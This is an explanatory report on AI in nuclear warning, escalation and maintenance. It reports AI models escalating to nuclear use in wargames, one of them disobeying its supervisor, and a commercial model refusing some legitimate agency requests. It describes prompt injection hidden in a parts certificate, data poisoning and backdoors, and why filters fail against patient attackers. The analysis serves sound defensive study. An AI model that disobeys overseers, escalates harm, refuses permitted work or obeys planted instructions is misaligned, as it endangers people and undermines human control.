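In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for a single AI engine to identify space and missile threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the engine would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and produce "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds. Peck describes it as a tool for missile defence and does not say that it would feed the nuclear warning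 conferences. If it did, an officer comparing the satellite and radar evidence on its screen would be comparing two outputs of the same software.

Confidence scores can mislead, too. Attacks are so rare that developers have to overrepresent them in the training data. If half the training examples were attacks, the single detector in the table could report 99.9 percent confidence in an alarm that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Developers can correct for this only if they have a reasonable estimate of how rare attacks are, and nobody knows that with any precision. Officers prone to automation bias would be especially likely to take the score at face value.

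There is still a serious argument for using a single model. It can combine faint signs from two sensors that neither would have reported alone, so in principle it can outperform two separate detectors, but it is difficult to prove that it does.

To match the two independent sensors in the table, the single model would need a false-positive rate of one in a million. To be 95 percent confident of that rate, engineers would have to test the model on about three million harmless events without a false alarm. At 6,500 events a month, collecting that many would take 38 years. Confirming a rate of 0.1 percent for each sensor takes about 3,000 events, or two weeks' worth. The engineers would still have to show that the two sensors err independently, but they have a good argument for this because the sensors rely on different physics.

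Shared software can make warning sensors less independent of each other, even without AI. The Space Force is building a ground system called FORGE to process data from both its existing infrared satellites and the new ones. Space Operations Command says FORGE will improve speed and accuracy, and it may well do so. But a flaw in the shared software could affect several constellations at once, leaving radar as the only independent check.

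*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) proposes using several algorithms trained on different data. This would help with ordinary errors in one data set. It would help less with detecting attacks, because developers might train all the algorithms on simulations that share assumptions about how an enemy would strike.

### Missed attacks

Hart and Goldwater called the balance between false alarms and missed attacks "a continuing problem". In the example, requiring two sensors to agree raises the chance of missing an attack from about 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and delays any warning until the radar data arrive.

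Strategic Air Command accepted a similar delay after June 1980. Its duty officer previously had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. The new instructions required him, in most conditions, to first compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors.

Wright argues that the United States would lose little by waiting for impact before retaliating. In 2015, even if an attack had destroyed all 450 land-based missiles in their silos, American submarines could have retaliated with about 1,050 warheads. Supporters of the option to launch on warning reply that it helps deter such an attack. Wright's argument seems stronger, at least while submarines remain hard to find, though Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors could make them easier to find. A government that did not plan to launch before impact could demand much stronger evidence of an attack,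 which would improve safety more than most software improvements would.

### What a model has never met

Higgins notes that the lack of real data from nuclear conflict could cause a warning model to fail when it mattered. This is a much bigger problem for recognizing a nuclear attack on the United States, of which there are no real examples, than for telling whether a hot spot is a missile. Satellites have recorded missile launches for more than 50 years, including those in the 1991 Gulf War, so a model can learn the second task from real examples.

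Even the easier task changes over time. The Northrop manager told C4ISRNET that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data, and that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. The new satellites may therefore produce kinds of noise that the old recordings don't contain. A model is least trustworthy just after such a change, as Petrov's satellites were in 1983. Three years of data from the new satellites would help, but might still not include a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

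Petrov concluded from general knowledge of strategy that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Developers could write this into a model as a rule, which would have helped with the five missiles reported in 1983 and the first two reported in June 1980, but not with the mass attack that appeared on screens in 1979. The rule could also lead the model to dismiss an accidental launch or a deliberately small attack.

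### Using AI to question an alarm

The most promising use of AI in missile warning is to check alarms, with no power to raise them. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, has described how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was one minute from calling Carter about a reported 2,200 Soviet missiles when his assistant rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, so a six-minute check could have used up nearly all of that time.

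A checking tool would query every satellite station and radar, look for tests in progress, compare the data reaching the command posts, and report any conflict. If it worked within the five seconds that the Defense Innovation Unit wants, it could have exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 almost at once. It would also have shown Petrov immediately that the radars had found nothing, but any missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon, so he would have had to wait for a meaningful answer. Much of this is ordinary software, and AI would be useful mainly for recognising faults that nobody had listed in advance.

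*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative paper, describes AI for reliable communications and decision support as relatively low in risk and likely to be stabilising. A checking tool fits that description reasonably well. Developers could also test it against known answers by replaying old recordings with planted faults, including those of 1979 and 1980.

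The tool could still do harm by leading officers to doubt a real attack. To limit this risk, they would need to see the original satellite and radar reports beside its findings, and be able to continue without it if it failed. A mistaken doubt might then delay them by a minute or two, whereas an unquestioned false alarm could start a nuclear war.

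## How could AI raise the risk of escalation?

Even without a false alarm, a conventional war could escalate, growing in intensity or scope until one side used nuclear weapons. AI could make this more likely even if it had no control over those weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, predicts that no government will let a machine decide on a launch, but argues that AI makes people more likely to choose war through arms races, miscalculation and faster weapons. The argument relies mostly on historical comparisons, and nobody has measured how much AI changes the chance of war. The argument is easiest to judge as several separate chains of events, because some contain much weaker steps than others.

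### Fear of losing hidden forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons surviving a surprise attack. American, British and French submarines survive by hiding in the deep ocean. Russia and China keep their submarines in defended waters near home, and they rely on mobile land-based missiles much more than the United States does. AI could help an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles by detecting faint patterns in large amounts of sensor data.

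Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking all four is about 6 percent. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 90 percent, the chance of sinking all four rises to 66 percent. That still leaves a one-in-three chance of nuclear retaliation, which no sensible leader would accept, but the country that owns the submarines may not want to rely on its opponent being sensible.

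A state that fears losing its missiles to a first strike might send its mobile missiles out of their bases early in a crisis, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch on warning. The opponent would see missiles moving and raise its own alert level, which would seem to confirm the first state's fear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, describes this as pressure to use weapons or lose them.

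The argument that better detection could lead to escalation is weakest on the technology. Ford, a former senior US arms control official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that neither Russia nor China can yet find US submarines on patrol. Ford adds that a submarine, once found, must still be sunk, and that it isn't obvious which side would gain most from better detection. US forces also struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

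But a country's fear that its rival can find its submarines can be enough to cause escalation, even if the rival can't. That fear is hard to remove because the rival has no easy way to prove that it lacks the capability. AI Frontiers points out that governments can count a rival's ships and bombers but not its AI capabilities. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles.

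### Acting faster than leaders can consult

If a drone sinks a patrol boat during a standoff and both militaries use AI to plan their responses, each has a reason to act first. Leaders may then let commanders follow the software's recommendations without waiting for approval, and the two sides could exchange several rounds of strikes before their governments have spoken.

One participant in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that slow responses can help calm a crisis, because diplomats and other human channels need time to work. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, US officials considered many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them, according to AI Frontiers.

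The same commentary blames AI for helping to guide hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This probably overstates the effect, because infrared satellites would still detect the rocket that launches the glider, and the first warning would arrive about as early as before. The president would mainly have less time to decide after getting radar confirmation and a good estimate of the target. Engineers also built manoeuvring warheads long before modern machine learning, so AI is only partly to blame.

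### Conventional strikes that hit nuclear forces

Ford considers AI in conventional war a greater nuclear danger than AI inside nuclear command and control. The chain might go like this:

1. A commander asks targeting software which strikes would do most to weaken the enemy's conventional forces.
2. The software ranks a communications centre near the top of the list.
3. The centre also carries orders to the enemy's nuclear forces, but nobody has put that in the data.
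4. After the strike, the enemy's leaders lose contact with some of their missiles. They can't tell whether this was an accident or the start of an attempt to disarm them.
5. They disperse the remaining missiles, or fire them while they still can.

People could make the same mistake without AI, but faster targeting makes it more likely. Ford cites a report that an operator using the Maven targeting system can approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. If one in 200 targets (an invented figure) in a similar war with a nuclear state also served its nuclear forces, there would be more than 50 chances to make this mistake in four weeks.

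AI could also help here, since software can check every target against a list of forbidden ones without making mistakes from fatigue. This only works if the list is right, though, and the defender has good reasons to keep secret which cables and command posts its nuclear forces use.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related sites, and says that India launched "such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Kimball does not name the target or explain what AI contributed. If this description is accurate, the case is evidence that such strikes happen, but it is not evidence that they lead to nuclear use, because Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

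### Misreading a rival's automation

A leader who sees a rival's forces move usually assumes that someone ordered it. If an autonomous system moved or fired because of a software error, the rival's government might not know why either, and its denial that it gave the order would sound like a lie.

Replacing crews with machines may also make governments more willing to take risks. Ford quotes an article in *Time* about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a crewed US warship through the blockade would be a bold step, but sending an uncrewed submersible would feel less confrontational, and so would China's decision to sink it. But each side might judge its own step by the lives at stake and the other's by its apparent intent. Washington might think it had risked only a machine, while Beijing saw an American attempt to break the blockade.

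Defensive software can cause similar confusion. If an AI tool wrongly reported that a rival had begun to attack the nuclear communications network, leaders might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to follow. Fake images add to the problem. AI Frontiers notes that US and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated pictures online.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what happens when language models play the leaders themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. Each simulation had eight fictional countries, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 turns, each representing one day. Each turn, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios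 and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21 percent of its actions in the scenario that began without a conflict. Because each simulation contained hundreds of actions, this was an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation, though the average doesn't show how many of the ten runs included one. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

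All these models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and in some simulations a model disobeyed its supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike.

The most widely reported experiment came from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

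On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do. Each then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that took the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, in which the game replaced the chosen action with an action up to three steps higher on this scale.

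Payne reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 percent of games, or 20 of the 21. A game counted if either side reached that threshold even once, and games averaged about 16 turns. Some news coverage wrongly reported that the models chose nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time.

The definition of "use" is also broad. It covers a limited strike on a military target and every higher step on the ladder, including two that are threats to destroy cities, so a game could count even if nobody fired a weapon. Payne says leaders made such threats three times without earlier nuclear use. If all three came from different games in which no strike followed, the share would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 percent, which is still very high. The counts also include strikes that the accident rule caused. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, both times by accident after choosing a lower step, while Gemini chose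 it once.

Two other results may matter more than the headline figure. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in only 17 percent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline games also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it look much safer than it was.

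### A larger test with a different result

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Of the later tests, this is the closest to Payne's, but the models answered single questions and had no opponent to beat, so it isn't a replication.

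Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Format | 150 simulations with eight countries | 21 games between two countries | Single multiple-choice questions |
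| Reward for escalating | No fixed way to win | More violent action gained territory | None |
| What counted as nuclear use | Any action in the nuclear category | A tactical strike or any higher step, including threats against cities | Choosing "use of nuclear force" |
| Result | 0 to 0.21% of actions, or about 7% for the raw model | 95% of games | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Human players | None | None | None |

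The 95 percent and 2 percent figures are closer than they look, because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of decisions. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of its decisions, and the decisions were independent, 47 percent of games of that length would include nuclear use. The different ways of counting could explain about half the gap. Payne's rules, scenarios and accidents probably explain much of the rest.

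### Do the simulations say anything about real crises?

Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". Judging by public statements, that is true of governments. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was about nuclear decisions. A secret project, however, would be unlikely to appear in published requests. Some analysts do want machines to have a larger role. Ford sees "some logic" in fully autonomous nuclear warfighting once an all-out nuclear war has begun, when the only aim left is to destroy enemy weapons quickly.

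A language model is far more likely to advise a staff officer than to replace a president, and the most worrying result for that role is inconsistency. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, the five answers to the same escalation question included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations 24 percent of the time. An officer who asked only once could get a recommendation to threaten nuclear force without knowing that the same model might recommend restraint if asked again.

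Prompts affect the results. In one scenario, Payne told the players that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action, so it is unsurprising that the models considered a nuclear strike. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike raised one model's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points. The choice of country mattered more, with an average rate of 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States.

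The country effect isn't stable either. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

This sensitivity is a good reason not to treat any percentage from these studies as a model's natural level of aggression. But it offers little reassurance about real use, because a staff officer's prompt in a crisis would also be full of threats and deadlines.

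Human players might also escalate under these rules, because a simulated nuclear strike kills nobody and, in Payne's game, gains territory. Nobody has published results from people playing the same game, so the 95 percent figure can't be compared with human play. Payne also points out that the world's record of nuclear restraint covers only 80 years and could partly reflect luck.

The most direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US–China crisis. Over two moves, players recommended a response to the president and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would hold back where models would not. Rivera and colleagues say that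 people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models in their study, but they did not test this themselves.

### Could AI help staffs avoid escalation?

In the commentary *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) argues that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", but that "responsible actors cannot cede to a computer the decision to employ" nuclear weapons.

Simulations could plausibly help military staffs anticipate escalation, because software can play thousands of wargames a year while people can play only a few. A staff could look for moves shared by most of the games that ended in nuclear use. Payne's games produced one useful warning. GPT-5.2's opponents predicted from its restraint that it would never strike, and they lost when it did so as a deadline approached. A staff planning to give an opponent an ultimatum should consider whether the deadline could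 lead a previously restrained opponent to strike.

Simulated crises are much more useful for the ideas they produce than for how often they end in nuclear use. If 60 percent do, that doesn't mean a real crisis has a 60 percent chance of ending that way, since a change in the rules or the prompt could produce a very different number. Payne accepts this and says researchers must first compare the models with known patterns of human reasoning.

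Ford makes a separate case for AI support during an attack. Software might quickly work out the consequences of sparing certain targets in a prepared strike, which could allow a smaller response with fewer civilian deaths. Ford compares this with the few prepared options available now, not with an ideal team of advisers who have days to think. The comparison is fair, but the benefit depends on the software correctly predicting consequences that nobody would have time to check.

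### Would automation make nuclear threats work better?

Nuclear threats often fail because carrying them out would be suicidal. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helped Estonia, NATO might doubt that a Russian leader would invite nuclear retaliation. A machine that would launch automatically might remove that doubt, because the leader would no longer have a choice.

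*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment that tested this idea on members of the British parliament and the general public. Participants read the Estonian scenario, which included a Russian nuclear threat against countries such as Britain. Participants found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

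Some researchers fear that a government might automate its nuclear weapons to protect a conquest. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, was by contrast defensive, meant to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it would have passed launch authority to a lower-level official, whereas Ford describes it as launching the remaining weapons itself. The difference matters because an official could still refuse. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

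The experiment is decent evidence about first reactions to such a threat, but real governments would be harder to convince. Russia would have to prove that the system existed and that its leaders could not switch it off, because otherwise the threat would be little more credible than an ordinary one. But if they could not switch it off, software would have to determine what counted as NATO intervention, and it might start a nuclear war that no leader wants by misclassifying a reconnaissance drone or an aid convoy as the start of an intervention.

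### Which of these dangers involve logistics and maintenance tools?

Most uses of AI in nuclear operations don't raise the risk of escalation. A program that predicts when a bomber's pump will fail can't be used to find a submarine, choose a target or threaten another country. The Federation of American Scientists lists maintenance and logistics among the lower-risk uses it says the US government should try first.

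The main exception is that an adversary could misread force movements, because logistics tools influence where forces go and when. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a planning tool predicts a storm and recommends moving refuelling aircraft to the Pacific two days early. A maintenance tool predicts heavier flying and recommends finishing repairs on several bombers at once. Both suggestions save time, and two officers in different commands approve them.

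Chinese analysts then see tankers moving forward and more bombers ready to fly, as they would before an attack. China sends its mobile missiles out of their bases, and US commanders see that as preparation for war. Both tools correctly optimised for weather and aircraft availability, but their data did not include the negotiations due to start the next day.

Human planners can cause the same misunderstanding, but they may notice that the timing looks bad, especially if a movement takes a week to arrange. Faster tools give them less time to notice. The risk is greatest for large, visible movements in a crisis, so a command could have someone who knows how the rival interprets such movements review them. This would use up a little of the time saved but would not delay routine parts orders.

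Tools approved for one task can also end up being used closer to nuclear decisions, which the Federation calls "function creep". A maintenance program might begin by estimating which missiles need new parts. Planners could later use its estimates to decide which missiles to include in a strike option, and then to predict how many will still work next month. If the prediction is far fewer, the overdue repairs become an argument for acting soon.

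## What security weaknesses does AI add?

An adversary could weaken a nuclear force without reaching a launch system. It could falsify the records that staff use to decide which parts to order, or steal enough of them to work out which missiles won't fly. Spies and saboteurs could do both before AI, but AI tools give them new ways to reach the records, and a tool with access to every file is a more valuable target than any single file.

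### How attackers can exploit AI

Anyone who can change a model's training data can change how the model behaves. If someone marks worn-out pumps as healthy in repair records, a failure-prediction tool trained on those records will learn to ignore signs of wear. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker can also train a backdoor into a model, which then behaves normally until a particular phrase or situation appears. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, worries that a rogue developer at the supplier could "poison the model" so that it gave false answers on purpose or ignored instructions, according to Ma (2026) in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*.

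An attacker can misdirect a language model without tampering with it, by hiding instructions in the documents it reads. The model receives the user's request and the documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish which parts to treat as instructions. A parts certificate might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, that instructs any AI to list the part as inspected. A tool that only drafts summaries would then produce a false summary, which somebody may question, but an agent with permission to edit records could enter the false inspection itself.

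Sensitive material can leak when staff type it into a supplier's system, when a model trained on it repeats it, or when a tool answers someone who shouldn't have access. Suppliers can largely prevent the first kind of leak. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cannot see what Pentagon users type into them. The evidence came from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut it.

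All these problems are harder to detect because engineers can't inspect a neural network as they can ordinary code. Testers can only try inputs and check the outputs, so a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase will pass every test that doesn't include that phrase.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that large general-purpose models "inherently" give attackers more routes into military systems, partly because military models are not separate enough from commercial ones. This is a good argument about language models, which usually start from a commercial product, but it applies much less to a small model that the Air Force trains on its own repair records.

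### How well do the defences hold?

Khlaaf and West call the safeguards that developers add after probing a model for harmful outputs "insufficient and brittle". They don't give a failure rate, and none seems to be public for the tools that nuclear units use. They do give the reliability levels that engineers use for safety equipment, which run from 1 to 4. The table applies the minimum reliability for each level to a filter that blocks hidden instructions, assuming that an attacker plants 100 instructions and that each has an independent chance of getting through.

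| Share blocked | Safety level | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through | Tests without a failure needed to confirm the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | Almost certain | About 30 |
| 99% | 2 | 63% | About 300 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1% | About 30,000 |

A patient attacker would probably get past even a filter that blocks 99 percent of attacks. Real attackers would also succeed more often than the table suggests, because they can change the wording until something works and then reuse it. Testing a filter 30,000 times against a fixed list of known attacks therefore proves much less than testing a valve 30,000 times, because attackers look for weaknesses the list doesn't cover.

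Official approval doesn't show that a model is secure either. Khlaaf and West quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, as saying that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". In June 2025 the Pentagon and another agency nevertheless cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work in the cloud. That clearance mainly covers the security of the computers that host a model, and a well-protected computer will still run a model that follows a hidden instruction.

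It is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage they can do. If the tool can read maintenance records but not change them, a hidden instruction can still cause it to mislead a person but can't make it falsify the records.

### What pooled maintenance records could reveal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. He was writing about surveillance of Americans, but AI could assemble a similar picture of a missile force.

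The single interface the Air Force wants for the Minuteman III would gather data from about 60 systems. One unclassified record might show that a guidance part has been on back order since March. Another might show that a repair team has booked rooms near a missile field, and a third that a silo's inspection has been postponed twice. Each record reveals very little, but together they could show which missiles are off alert and why.

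Some of this information would hardly help an adversary. Davis's published figures already imply that about eight missiles are out of action at any time. Learning which eight would let an adversary aim a few warheads elsewhere. An adversary would gain much more from learning that a part in every missile is wearing out and that only one company still makes it, because the adversary would then know when the force will be in trouble and which factory to sabotage.

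US rules allow officials to classify a collection of facts even if each fact is unclassified on its own. Normally a person decides to put such a collection together and can ask for a review. An AI tool could produce one in seconds in response to an innocent question about spare parts.

Leaving the data in 60 places is also risky, because every one of those systems needs protection and a theft from a local hard drive may go unnoticed. A single well-guarded system could be more secure overall if it answers each user only from records that user could already open. Without that restriction, one stolen password exposes everything. With it, the tool sees fewer records and will miss some of the patterns the Air Force is buying it to find.

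### How a false forecast could lower readiness

Suppose ten units of a certain part fail each year across the missile force, and the Air Force orders replacements according to an AI forecast. An intruder alters enough repair records to lower the forecast to six. If there are no spares in stock, four more missiles go off alert each year for lack of the part. After two years, 16 missiles are out of action instead of eight, which lowers readiness from 98 to 96 percent.

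Staff could easily blame the decline on the missile's age. They could discover the fraud by comparing each forecast with the number of parts that later failed, unless the intruder had altered that number too. A warehouse's separate count of the parts it issued would be a better check.

Losing eight missiles would not make a first strike attractive to anyone. Discovering the falsified records might do more harm than the shortage. If staff found them during a crisis, they wouldn't know how many other records were false, and leaders might take the tampering as preparation for an attack.

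### What separate networks prevent

Militaries keep classified networks apart from the internet, which stops some of these attacks but not others.

| Threat | Does separation stop it? |
| --- | --- |
| An outsider sends commands to the tool over the internet | Largely, as long as nobody has connected the networks by mistake |
| The supplier reads users' questions or switches the model off | Yes, if the model runs entirely on computers the government controls |
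| An imported document contains hidden instructions | No, because they arrive with the document |
| Someone corrupted the model before delivery | No, because the flaw arrives with the model |
| An insider misuses a valid account | No, although it is harder to get stolen material out |

Separation also delays repairs. When a supplier fixes a flaw, the old version stays in use until staff have tested the new one and transferred it to the separated network. An AI tool is most useful when it can draw on many databases, so its users will keep asking for more connections between networks that were deliberately kept apart.

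### Dependence on a few suppliers

According to Ma, Claude was the only AI model authorised for the Pentagon's classified work until early 2026. If several commands rely on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once.

Michael wants several suppliers on identical terms because, he said, "I need redundancy". Redundancy would protect the Pentagon if one company failed or withdrew, but it would help less against hidden instructions, which are a problem for language models in general. A spare supplier also helps only if staff have already tested their tools with its model, because two models can respond differently to the same request.

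New versions from the same supplier raise a similar problem. A copy of Claude on a government system does not change by itself, and Anthropic can improve it only by training a new model to replace it. Users can keep a version they have tested, but its information about parts and suppliers will become more and more outdated. If they replace it, they have to test everything again.

A supplier's safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with it to fix this. A public health agency can usually wait for a fix, but a command centre on alert may not be able to.

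### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented conflict between a government and an AI supplier began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, argued that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

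A nuclear scenario made the dispute worse. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude against hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. The Washington Post's account, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), describes the threat as an intercontinental ballistic missile. Officials said Amodei replied that they could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence.

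Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call in real time to request an exception to one of the restrictions. Both sides may be partly right, if the leaders meant exceptions in general and the drafts already covered missile defence. The question was about shooting down a missile, not firing one. A senior defence official told the Post that the human-in-the-loop policy for nuclear use still applied.

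In January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning that the software might stop working during the next operation. He said the Pentagon's leaders then realised how dependent they were on one company.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger and a necessity. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which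 he formalised in March under two laws.

The order soon affected nuclear weapons work. NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Neither of the disputed restrictions concerned designing or maintaining warheads. An office can therefore lose a tool over a dispute about something it never does. In this case, the government caused the interruption, while Amodei was offering to keep the models available during a transition.

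Two courts have since reached opposite results, under different laws.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | Struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
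| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon has installed it | Yes, when it trains each new version |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The courts disagree less about the technology than these results suggest. A supplier that has no control over an installed model may still decide how the next one behaves. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, but the appeals judges doubted that a model's behaviour could be predicted. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the majority opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the possibility of "overly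 constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. He added that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

However, the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, replacing it with another such model doesn't make the Pentagon's software easier to inspect. The Pentagon's best reply is that trust in the supplier matters more when nobody can inspect the product. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeal, thought the law was not meant to cover a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. Her distinction is useful for security because users can plan around a known limit but not a hidden one.

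By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In early September a senior official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation that the panel upheld stays in force until the court acts.

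### Does AI protect networks more than it endangers them?

AI makes networks more complicated, but it also helps defend them, and Cotton and Davis have promoted it for protecting NC3. Intrusion-detection software typically learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual, across far more data than analysts could read. Strategic Command says it uses high-quality data to detect intrusions. That quality matters a great deal because software trained while an intruder is already inside the network may learn to treat the intrusion as normal.

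The government appears to value these tools. In April 2026, while fighting Anthropic in court, it was discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos, which was offered for defensive cybersecurity. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. But a model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them. An attacker can use a flaw the day it is found, while the operators of an old NC3 system may need months to fix it and prove that the system still works.

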